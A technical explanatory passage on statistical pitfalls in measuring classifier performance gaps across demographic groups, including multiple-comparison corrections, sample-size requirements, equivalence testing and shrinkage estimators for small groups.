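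But many classifiers give one answer for everybody, so their scores depend on whose labels the test set uses. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a comment targets with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave higher ratings to comments about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to comments about Asian people. If the test labels came from the targeted group, a classifier that agreed perfectly with outsiders would therefore seem to over-flag comments about women and miss toxic comments about Asian people.

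### Who and what gets into the data

The process that selects cases for a dataset can also create or hide gaps between groups. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the dataset includes 80% of the negatives in both groups, but 50% of the positives in one group and only 25% in the other. If both groups had a base rate of 0.5 in the full population, their base rates in the dataset would be 0.38 and 0.24. A model with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 would then have an F1 of 0.75 for the first group and 0.66 for the second, although its F1 in the full population would be 0.80 for both.

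The harm from selection depends on what determines which cases enter the data. If selection depends only on the features and the group, the best group-aware model still gives correct risks for the full population. If selection depends only on the label, the risks are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in every group. If selection depends on the label together with the group or the features, neither result is guaranteed. An evaluator can't detect the problem from the selected data, and weighted evaluation may also be misleading, so the evaluator has to know or assume how the selection worked.

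Kumar and colleagues chose the comments in the toxicity data by their score from an existing toxicity classifier, and only 5% came from the lowest tenth of the scale. The 45% base rate therefore doesn't describe ordinary social media, where most comments are harmless, and the model's precision would probably be lower there. Zhang and Çöltekin removed annotators with fewer than 20 labels. If people who find the comments upsetting tend to quit early, this filter removes some of the annotators most likely to call a comment toxic, and it could affect some groups more than others.

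### An explained gap can still do harm

A statistical explanation for a model's errors does not reduce the harm to the people affected. In the label-shift example, the best possible group-aware model misses 54% of the positives in the group with the lower base rate, compared with 16% in the other group. If the positives are patients with a treatable disease, more than half of those in the lower-base-rate group go untreated. A hospital could reasonably decide to accept more false alarms to find them.

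Chouldechova gives the example of sentencing in which a high-risk rating means prison and a low one doesn't. If the false positive rate is twice as high for one group, its members who would not reoffend are twice as likely to go to prison as those in the other group who would not reoffend. The difference in base rates explains this gap but doesn't make it fair to them.

Criminal history also didn't fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the severity of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. Even if the adjustment had removed the whole gap, one could still ask whether these factors should count. Pfohl and colleagues likewise say that their analysis assumes accurate prediction serves fairness, and that nobody should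 take this for granted.

They also warn that weighted evaluation can hide a model's poor fit. In the example with complicated cases, the mix of cases explained the entire gap between the groups. But the model may be only 70% accurate on complicated cases because its training data contained few of them, and a better model might reach 85%. Weighted evaluation would give a difference of zero for both models.

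Holding the risk score constant has a similar weakness. A model that gives everyone in a group the same score, equal to the group's base rate, passes the test even though its scores don't distinguish between members of the group.

Before concluding that a group's cases are harder, it is worth checking whether another model can predict them better. In the census experiments, a separately trained model did better on the "Other" group, so at least part of the problem was the original model's fit.

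## Comparing many groups: inflated gaps and tests of difference

Readers of a per-group table tend to look first at the best and worst groups. The gap between them usually exaggerates how much the model's performance varies, because chance often raises the top group's score and lowers the bottom group's.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of ten groups, and the test set has 50 people from each. The standard error of a group's accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057. The highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution are 3.08 standard deviations apart on average. So on average the best group will score about 0.89 and the worst about 0.71, a gap of about 17 points, although the true gap is zero.

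The expected gap grows with the number of groups and shrinks with their size. These are the values, in percentage points, if the true accuracy is 0.8 everywhere:

| Number of groups | 50 people each | 500 people each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 6 |
| 20 | 21 | 7 |
| 40 | 24 | 8 |

The roughly 75 groups in Zhang and Çöltekin's tables range in size from 38 labels to over 8,000, and most of the gap expected by chance comes from the small ones. If five groups had the same true F1 and each had a standard error of 0.068, as in the non-binary hate speech row, their highest and lowest measured F1 scores would differ by 0.16 on average.

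### Disparity summaries

A disparity summary is one number that condenses the differences across groups. Developers use such numbers to compare models or to decide whether a model needs fixing. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them:

| Summary | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Max–min difference | Best group's score minus worst group's score |
| Max–min ratio | Best group's score divided by worst group's score |
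| Maximum absolute difference | Largest distance between any group's score and the mean |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from the mean |
| Variance | Sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by the number of groups minus one |
| Generalized entropy index | An inequality measure from economics, applied to each group's score divided by the mean |

Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and spaced the groups' true scores evenly up to 0.9. All six summaries were too high on average, and the error grew as the number of groups increased and each group got smaller. A model's performance could therefore seem to vary more across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups, even if the true variation were the same.

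For the variance, one can calculate the size of the error. Write each group's observed score as its true score μₖ plus an independent error with standard error σₖ, and let K be the number of groups. The expected square of an observed score is μₖ² + σₖ², so the errors add σₖ² to each group's square. They also add a little to the square of the mean, which the variance subtracts. Together this gives

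expected observed variance = true variance + average of σₖ²

In the example with ten groups of 50, the true variance is 0 and the average of σₖ² is 0.16/50 = 0.0032. The corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of this average from the observed variance and sets any negative result to zero. Statisticians have used it since the 1950s, and it later became popular for measuring how much results differ between medical or psychological studies.

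The correction also works for F1, using the standard errors from the section on sampling error. The hate speech scores by gender are 0.735, 0.711 and 0.711, with a variance of 0.0002. The average squared standard error is about 0.0016, eight times the variance, so the corrected variance is zero. But nearly all of the 0.0016 comes from the non-binary group, whose noise would also hide a real difference between women and men.

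#### Why the bootstrap needs a second correction

The bootstrap seems like an easy way to put an interval around a disparity summary, but it makes the upward bias worse. The observed scores already contain sampling error, and resampling adds about as much again. For a group of n people with a true accuracy of μ, the variance of a resampled score is

2μ(1−μ)/n − μ(1−μ)/n²

which is nearly twice the sampling variance of the original score. Lum and colleagues' double-corrected estimator subtracts the average of this larger amount from the variance in each bootstrap sample.

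They tested all three versions on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in total. This is how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance:

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
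| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups were truly equal, the usual bootstrap interval missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 simulations. The double-corrected interval contains the true value more than 95% of the time in this case because a variance can't be negative, so the interval can only miss zero by being too high.

Lum and colleagues then trained a model on the Adult dataset, 1994 census records of 48,842 people, to predict who earns over $50,000. The smallest of eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for the variance of recall excluded zero for both race and age. This isn't strong evidence of a disparity, because observed scores are almost never exactly equal, so uncorrected intervals would almost always exclude zero. The double-corrected intervals included zero. The model may still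 treat some groups worse, but these data can't establish it.

### Testing one group against the rest

A disparity summary doesn't identify which group differs. To find out, one can compare each group with everyone else. Comparing a group with the overall score would include its own members on both sides of the comparison, though this matters little when the group is small. Comparing it with the best-scoring group is riskier, because that group's score is probably inflated by luck.

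For recall, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(r₁(1−r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1−r₂)/n₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two recalls and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of positives. If the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, it is significant at the 5% level. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference is zero.

The standard error of a difference in F1 is also the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. On toxicity, annotators with doctorates have an F1 about 0.12 lower than everyone else's. If all labels are independent, the standard error of this gap is 0.041 and the p-value is about 0.003. With the clustering assumed earlier (a correlation of 0.3 between labels from one person), the standard error rises to 0.065 and the p-value to about 0.06.

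#### Correcting for many tests

Even the p-value of 0.003 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctoral row is one of about 75 and was singled out partly for being so low. If none of the 75 groups truly differed from the rest, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about four on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.00067 for 75 tests. The doctoral row would not pass that limit even with independent labels. The correction keeps the probability of one or more false alarms at 5% or less. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) recommends it only for groups that don't overlap. The guarantee also holds for overlapping groups, but the correction is then often stricter than necessary.

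The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It tolerates some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged groups. One sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and flags that group and all those above it. Here is an invented example with ten groups, five of which have p-values above 0.05 and are not shown:

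| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without a correction, five groups count as different. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four and Bonferroni one.

Results on real data depend on the dataset. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compared each subgroup's recall with everyone else's on three common benchmarks and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. On average, 61 of 221 subgroups differed significantly on the Adult data and 27 of 35 on COMPAS. On German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants, the average was 0.3 of 31. Only about 500 of those applicants were in the test set, so the model may treat the groups alike, or the groups may be too small to tell.

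A difference between groups can remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but this doesn't show what caused it. On toxicity, the F1 of 0.904 for transgender annotators is so far above the rest that the difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, even if each person's labels counted as only one observation. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the score, but a high base rate could.

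Some audits test whether a disparity exceeds an acceptable level, or tolerance, instead of whether it differs from zero. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines this test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so it flags a subgroup only if there is good evidence that its disparity exceeds the tolerance.

### How many positives a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a gap of a given size if that gap exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose the model's recall is 0.75 for a very large comparison group and 0.65 for a small one. The small group then needs

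n = ((1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.10)² ≈ 156 positives

The 0.84 comes from the 80% power, since 80% of a normal distribution lies below 0.84 standard deviations above its mean. Smaller gaps need many more positives:

| Recall in the small group | Gap to 0.75 | Positives needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 610 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 156 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 71 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 40 |

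If the comparison group is the same size as the small group, detecting a gap of 0.10 requires about 330 positives in each. With a Bonferroni correction for 75 tests, it requires about 350 in the small group, even if the comparison group is very large.

In the hate speech data, where 43% of labels are positive, 156 positives correspond to about 360 labels. The clustering assumed earlier raises this to about 760. The test set has 64 labels from non-binary annotators. If 27 of those are positive, as in the earlier invented matrix, the model's recall for them would have to be about 0.51 for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even assuming independent labels.

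*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows the same thing with simulated groups whose true recall was 15 points below everyone else's. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when a group had 5 positives, 52% when it had 30 and 95% when it had 120. In a related simulation, 7% of groups with no gap also came out as significant, so with 5 positives the test detected a real gap only slightly more often than it raised a false alarm.

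Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated 16 disease-prediction tasks and audited each one by 15 attributes, such as insurance status and income. For each attribute, they counted the diseases that showed a significant gap in error rates. This count had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the size of the gap. When they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could have detected, the correlation rose to 0.78. Whether an attribute shows a significant gap therefore depends partly on how much data is available for it.

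Testing the largest gap across all groups requires an especially large sample. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that a reliable test needs a random sample that grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. It proposes testing the average gap among the worst-off share of groups instead, for which the required sample grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 intersectional subgroups in a fairly modest European example with nine ethnic backgrounds, twelve nationalities and four other attributes. At these rates, going from 10 groups to 2,592 multiplies the required sample by about 260 for the largest gap and by about 16 for the average. However, the average can hide a large gap for a single group.

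### Ferrara and colleagues' size-adaptive test

Ferrara and colleagues, whose Bayesian intervals appeared in the section on sampling error, built a testing procedure for tables that contain both large and small groups. Their main tests concern selection rates, the share of each group the model predicts to be positive. A gap in selection rates does not by itself show a gap in performance, because even a model that makes no mistakes will select two groups at different rates if their base rates differ.

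The procedure counts positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error and checks whether the result is too large to attribute to chance, as in the test above. If any count is below 30, it computes a 95% Bayesian interval for the difference, using a flat prior, and treats the group as different if the interval excludes zero.

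The exact switching point makes little difference. On the Adult data, Ferrara and colleagues counted significant results over all subgroups and 20 random splits. A switching point of 1 gave 1,159 significant results, a switching point of 5 gave 1,118, and any switching point from 10 to 1,000 gave between 1,096 and 1,098.

#### Groups too small for any result

Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many people in a group of a given size must get a negative prediction for the result to be significant. If the model predicts "negative" for 30% of all people, a group of 10 needs at least 6 negative predictions. At 40% it needs 8, and at 50% it needs 9.

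If a model predicts "negative" for 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 people before even all-negative predictions can be a statistically significant difference. If the model treats the group like everyone else, the probability that all 35 predictions are negative is 0.9 to the power of 35, or about 2.5%, which is the usual limit for one side of a two-sided 5% test. With 34 people the probability is higher, so even all-negative predictions would not be significant. The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the sizes below this minimum a "no-power zone".

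The same reasoning applies to recall, but fewer positives are needed to detect a difference when the model does badly. If recall is 0.75 for everyone else, a group with two positives can't show a significantly lower recall, because the model would miss both 6% of the time even at that recall. It would miss three out of three only 1.6% of the time. A test on a very small group can therefore detect a complete failure but not a moderate one.

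#### Comparison with fixed thresholds

Many audits flag any group whose gap exceeds a fixed limit. Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a limit of ±0.1 on COMPAS and Adult, using 20 random splits and all combinations of race, age and sex. For some small groups, the fixed limit flagged a violation even though the interval for the gap included zero. In one small COMPAS group, this happened in about half the splits, while the test gave the same result in every split. In a large Adult group, the gap was below 0.1 but clearly different from zero under the test.

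They also tried a criterion that Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018, which multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. No single limit on this weighted gap could separate the groups with significant differences from the rest.

These comparisons show that the methods disagree, but not which one is right, because nobody knows the true gaps in these data. A statistically significant gap of 3 points in a large group may be real and still too small to matter. An appendix repeats the comparison for recall, where the intervals are wider and the test is conclusive in fewer cases.

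### The dispute over small groups

Treating every observed gap as real produces many false alarms in small groups. Developers who act on them may make a model worse for everyone to remove a disparity that never existed, and the change may not even help the group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* simulated groups with a real recall gap of 15 points but only about six positives each in the training data. A training method that penalized every observed gap cut the average gap by 9 points on the training data but by less than 4 on new data, because the rest of the apparent improvement came from fitting noise.

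Significance tests avoid most of these false alarms, but they rarely detect harm in small groups. The method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* mostly ignores gaps during training unless they are statistically significant. It did better in this simulation, cutting the gap by about 7 points on new data with a similar loss in overall performance. But according to the paper, the method may leave a real disparity uncorrected because the group is too small for the gap to be statistically significant.

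Kearns and colleagues' weighting makes reliable estimation possible by relaxing the standard for small groups, and Himmelreich and colleagues object to that relaxation. If the permitted weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never fail the audit, even if the model is wrong about everyone in it and right about everyone else. Labels from non-binary annotators make up 0.6% of the hate speech test set and 0.5% of the toxicity test set, so the non-binary group would be exempt in both.

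#### Three requirements for a fairness measure

Himmelreich and colleagues propose that any measure of fairness across many groups should meet three requirements:

- Minimal justice: the standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, especially if those groups already face discrimination.
- Consistent conceptualization: the formula should apply one idea of fairness throughout. A measure that demands equality, but allows severe discrimination as long as it affects few people, does not.
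- Incentive compatibility: the measure should not reward people for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong.

Size weighting also has trouble with the last requirement. Suppose accuracy is 0.15 for a group and 0.85 overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the auditor collects more data from this group and its share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14. The model then looks twenty times as unfair, even though neither accuracy has changed.

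Himmelreich and colleagues checked this by training models on increasingly large samples of a small group while keeping the rest of the data fixed. The weighted gap rose for every small group they examined on two datasets, and at least initially for nearly every small group on two others.

### Testing for good enough performance

They propose testing whether the model is good enough for every group, instead of whether it performs equally well for all of them. The first step is to choose one minimum for all groups, such as an accuracy of 0.70. An "optimist" then assumes that the model meets the minimum unless the data show that it doesn't, while a "pessimist" assumes that it falls short unless the data show that it meets the minimum.

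Both use the range m ± 1.64 × √(m(1−m)/n), where m is the group's accuracy and n its size. The optimist passes the model if the upper end is at least 0.70 for every group, and the pessimist passes it if the lower end is. Here is the result for the invented non-binary matrix, which has an accuracy of 0.75, and for a group of 6,018 labels with the same accuracy:

| Labels | Lower end | Upper end | Optimist | Pessimist |
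|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.66 | 0.84 | Pass | Fail |
| 6,018 | 0.74 | 0.76 | Pass | Pass |

For the small group, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data, because a good model can pass only with enough of it. The optimist's rule can discourage them from doing so, because a bad model is most likely to pass when it has been tested on little data. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In experiments with 18 datasets, however, more data usually raised the optimist's score as well, probably because the models also improved.

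The range is a version of the simple interval from the section on sampling error, so it has the same faults in the smallest groups. In one dataset, the pessimist's score was −0.11 and came from a subgroup of one person. A tiny group also passes the pessimist's test without real evidence if the model makes no errors on it. A Wilson interval would fix both problems.

A more basic objection is that "good enough" permits large inequalities. A model with accuracy of 0.98 for men and 0.72 for women would pass a minimum of 0.70. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is for. A minimum makes sense for a medical test that is useless below a certain recall, but it makes less sense for a hiring tool, where applicants compete with each other.

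### Showing that groups are nearly equal

Finding no significant difference between groups doesn't show that the model treats them equally, though developers sometimes conclude that it does. A test of the 64 non-binary labels would probably find no significant difference even if the model's recall were 10 points lower for this group. As Roy and colleagues point out, an audit's output looks identical whether there is no disparity or the subgroup was too small to show it.

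An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as some margin, say 0.05, and the model passes only if the data contradict this. The auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks whether all of it lies between −0.05 and 0.05. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that the model passes.

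The two kinds of test can give any combination of answers. These are approximate results for Zhang and Çöltekin's scores, treating labels as independent and the trained models as fixed:

| Comparison | F1 gap | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, hate speech | 0.024 | 0.006 to 0.042 | Yes | Yes |
| Non-binary annotators and everyone else, hate speech | −0.014 | −0.13 to 0.10 | No | No |
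| Doctorate holders and everyone else, toxicity | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.05 | Yes | No |

The scores for women and men differ significantly, but by less than the margin. The gap between the non-binary score and everyone else's is smaller than the gap between women and men, but the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence. Neither of the two significant differences would remain significant with the clustering assumed earlier.

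*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends using equivalence tests to decide whether a model passes, with margins from existing regulatory guidance. It notes that a significance test on a very large dataset will flag even trivial gaps. More data makes an equivalence test easier to pass if the true gap is within the margin.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Suppose recall is 0.75 in both groups and the comparison group is very large. For an 80% chance of showing that the two recalls are within 0.05 of each other, the small group needs about 640 positives. For a margin of 0.10, it needs about 160.

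*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own detector, uses a stricter version. The 99% interval for the difference in accuracy between two groups must lie within 2 percentage points of zero. With 1,280 cases per group, even an observed difference of zero passes only if accuracy is around 96% or higher. The evaluation describes a pass as a "genuine absence of group-dependent effects", but a pass only shows that the difference is probably smaller than 2 points.

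Many small groups will fail both tests. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such groups "unresolved", so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for a clean result. If there is reason to suspect harm, the paper suggests examining evidence that doesn't depend on the group's size, such as which features the model uses, how the decision procedure works and how the attribute could affect the outcome.

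## Estimating small groups with data from related groups

When a group is too small for any test to show whether the model performs differently for it, data from other groups can still help. If the model is correct about 70% of the time for nearly every group, a score of 60% from a few dozen people is probably due to chance. If scores vary widely between groups, the low score could easily reflect a real difference.

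Shrinkage means moving a noisy group estimate towards a more stable value, such as the overall mean. This biases the estimate but makes it vary much less from sample to sample. An estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so shrinkage reduces this error when it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

### Empirical Bayes

Suppose a group's accuracy is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.06, which corresponds to about 67 people. The mean over all groups is 0.70, and the groups' true scores vary around it with a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.03. Empirical Bayes treats the group's true score as a random draw from a normal distribution with this mean and spread. The group's own data then get the weight

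w = spread²/(spread² + SE²) = 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0036) = 0.2

and the estimate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.68. Its standard error is √w × 0.06 = 0.027, so the 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.73. The group's own data alone give 0.48 to 0.72. A large group with a standard error of 0.01 would get a weight of 0.9 and hardly move.

If the group's true score is 0.67, one spread below the mean, shrinkage introduces a bias of 0.024 but cuts the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.06 to 0.012. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) falls from 0.06 to 0.027. Shrinkage reduces the typical error for any true score between about 0.63 and 0.77, a range that includes nearly 99% of groups if the assumed distribution is right.

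The method is "empirical" because the mean and the spread are estimated from the data. One way to estimate the spread is the corrected variance from the previous section. Herlihy and colleagues use a version that gives large groups more weight. For the hate speech scores by gender, noise from the 64 non-binary labels had pushed the unweighted estimate to zero, but the weighted version gives a spread of about 0.013. If labels are independent, the F1 for non-binary annotators then becomes 0.72, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.75 instead of 0.58 to 0.85.

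Over 96% of the new estimate comes from the data on women and men. The narrow interval, which makes the new estimate look much better, depends on the assumption that non-binary annotators differ from the other two groups about as much as those two differ from each other, and three groups are far too few to check this.

An older method, the James–Stein estimator, moves all groups towards the mean by the same fraction, whatever their size. In the variant that Herlihy and colleagues tested, each group keeps this share of its distance from the mean:

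1 − (K−3)σ²/Σ nₖ(scoreₖ − mean)²

K is the number of groups, nₖ is the size of group k, and σ² is the variance of a single case. A negative result counts as zero. For ten groups with equal true scores, the sum is typically about 9σ², so each group keeps 1 − 7/9 = 0.22 of its distance. The 17-point gap that chance alone produced among ten groups of 50 in the previous section would shrink to about 4 points.

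James and Stein proved in 1961 that, with three or more groups, an estimator of this kind has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true scores are. The estimate for any one group can still get worse, because the proof applies only to the total over all groups.

### Structured regression

The overall mean is a crude target for a group like the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data. Other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80 are probably more informative. Herlihy and colleagues use all of them through a regression:

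1. Compute each group's raw score.
2. Estimate the variance of each score. A bootstrap within a group of six is unreliable, so they average the bootstrap results over all groups and assume that the variance is σ²/n, with the same σ² everywhere.
3. Describe each group by a list of features. In the diabetes data these are 32 indicators for the full combinations of race, age and gender, 10 indicators for single attribute values, and 7 explanatory features, such as the group's average number of earlier hospital stays and the share of its patients who were readmitted.
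4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the raw scores from these features. It minimizes Σ (predicted − raw)²/variance + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients).
5. Choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the regression on nine tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth, ten times over.

Dividing by the variance keeps the noisy score of a tiny group from distorting the fit. The second term is the lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If λ is 0, the regression reproduces the raw scores, because every group has its own indicator. If λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate.

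For example, suppose accuracy is 0.80 in general, 0.05 lower for people over 80, 0.01 higher for Hispanic patients and no different for women. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 is then 0.76. An indicator for this specific group can change the estimate, but with only six people in the group, the improvement in fit will rarely outweigh the penalty.

Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow here because they ignore the bias. Herlihy and colleagues therefore refit the model in a second stage that penalizes only the features the lasso dropped. To get the interval, they then repeatedly resample the differences between raw and fitted scores and refit the model.

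#### The diabetes test

Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population so that they would know the true scores. They drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions from that population. The classifier predicted readmission within 30 days and flagged the riskiest 20% of patients. They estimated six measures, including accuracy, precision and the false negative rate (one minus recall).

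Structured regression, empirical Bayes and James–Stein were all much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in small groups and empirical Bayes was marginally better in large ones, but the differences between the three methods were small. Most of the benefit therefore came from shrinking the estimates rather than from the choice of method.

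The intervals improved less than the estimates did. Structured regression produced intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, and they still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data, so the improvement helps, but a group of six is still too small for firm conclusions.

The test also included an earlier method from *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021). This method models how the classifier's risk scores depend on people's true outcome, group and other characteristics. It then simulates many scores for each group and computes the performance measures from them. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the model on held-out data and using the raw estimates if it fits badly. In their own experiments, the method was more accurate than raw estimates for small groups.

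In the diabetes test, however, it was less accurate than structured regression, and its intervals, though the narrowest of all, contained the true value much less often than they should. This may be because Herlihy and colleagues gave it no indicators for full combinations of attributes, so it was less able to fit a group that differed from what its race, age and gender would separately suggest.

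### SureMap

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, replace the single spread of empirical Bayes with a separate spread for each combination of attributes. With sex and age, their model is

true score = default + shared shift + sex effect + age effect + effect of this sex and age together

Each effect is a random draw with a mean of zero and its own spread, and a model with three attributes needs eight spreads. If age effects vary a lot and sex effects vary very little, the estimate for women over 64 will rely mostly on data from men over 64.

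To choose the spreads, SureMap minimizes Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the total squared error without knowing the true scores. With each group's error in units of its standard error, it is

Σ (estimate − raw score)²/SE² − K + 2 × Σ (change in each estimate when its own raw score rises by 1)

The last term is a penalty for copying noise. For the raw scores, the formula gives 0 − K + 2K = K. For a method that gives every group the same fixed value, the last term is zero, so this method does better by the formula if the raw scores' squared distances from the fixed value average less than twice the squared standard error. Tuning this way requires no held-out data, which is useful when data are scarce.

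In tests with one dataset at a time, SureMap was clearly more accurate than structured regression and James–Stein on diabetes and census data, mostly because it did better on the small groups. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as James–Stein. Most of the benefit came from the shared shift and the single-attribute effects.

SureMap can also combine data from several clients of the same AI developer. If many hospitals use one model, each can shrink its group scores towards the other hospitals' scores for the same groups. The hospitals only have to share each group's average, size and estimated variance, not patient records.

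Khodak and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts income, trained on data from Californians and evaluated separately in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, the typical state's error was half that of the raw scores, and it was larger in only two of the 50. In a second test, on speech recognition, errors were 2 to 3.5 times smaller for every simulated client, and data from even one other client helped.

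These tests left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, because their true scores were too uncertain to serve as a reference. The gains were therefore measured on groups that were small in the sample but not extremely rare in the full data.

### Unlabeled cases and model-generated labels

Sometimes a group has many cases but few known answers. For example, a company may have thousands of conversations with older customers, of which people have graded only 40. Prediction-powered inference uses an automatic judge, such as a language model, to grade all the conversations, then uses the human grades to correct for the judge's errors.

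Suppose the judge marks the system's answers as right in 78% of 1,000 conversations with older customers. Among the 40 that people also graded, the judge marks 85% as right and people mark 80%. The judge's figure seems to be 5 points too high, so the estimate is 78 − 5 = 73%. The human grades alone would give 80%, but the judge's results suggest that these 40 conversations were easier than average.

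The estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, as long as the 40 conversations are a random sample. But a poor judge adds noise. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, found that weak predictions raised the typical error from 8.2 to about 10.6 percentage points. Tuned versions of the estimate avoid most of this added error by relying less on a judge that predicts the human grades poorly.

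Kawano and colleagues then added shrinkage. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's language model phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded questions per type. As the prediction, they used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly:

| Estimate | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 8.2 |
| Raw score, corrected with predictions | 7.4 |
| Raw score, shrunk towards what the predictions imply for the task type | 6.7 |
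| Corrected and shrunk | 6.1 |
| Corrected and shrunk, with related task types grouped together | 5.9 |

Shrinking the raw scores towards a plain overall mean barely helped, probably because the types of task differ much more than the demographic groups in the diabetes data did, which makes the mean a poor guide to any one type. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) also shrinks towards the average prediction for each group. A group whose average prediction differs from the others' is then not pulled towards them.

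Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use the risk scores of several classifiers for the same task instead of a judge. They use a few labeled cases and many unlabeled ones to estimate the probability that a case with a given combination of scores is positive. They then draw the missing labels at random according to these probabilities, compute the performance measure, and average the results over many draws. In a test on emergency department records with 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled cases, the method reduced the error of subgroup estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

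Estimates based on only 20 labels spread over several groups are easy to improve on. In tests on whole datasets, the method's advantage for accuracy fell from a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels to 1.6 with 100. The method also assumes that a given score implies the same risk in every group. If patients in one group with a score of 70% have a risk of 50%, the filled-in labels will hide the problem that the evaluation is supposed to find.

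None of this would help much with the non-binary annotators. The classifier predicts their personal judgments, so a language model would have to predict what these particular people think. Adding more texts would not increase the number of annotators.

### When the small group really is badly served

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide the groups an evaluation is looking for. Suppose the group in the first example has a true score of 0.55:

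| | Own data | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 95% interval | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Distance from the true score | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Typical error over repeated samples | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Shrinkage doubles the typical error for this group. It also makes the wrong estimate look precise, since the interval around that estimate would almost never contain 0.55 in repeated samples.

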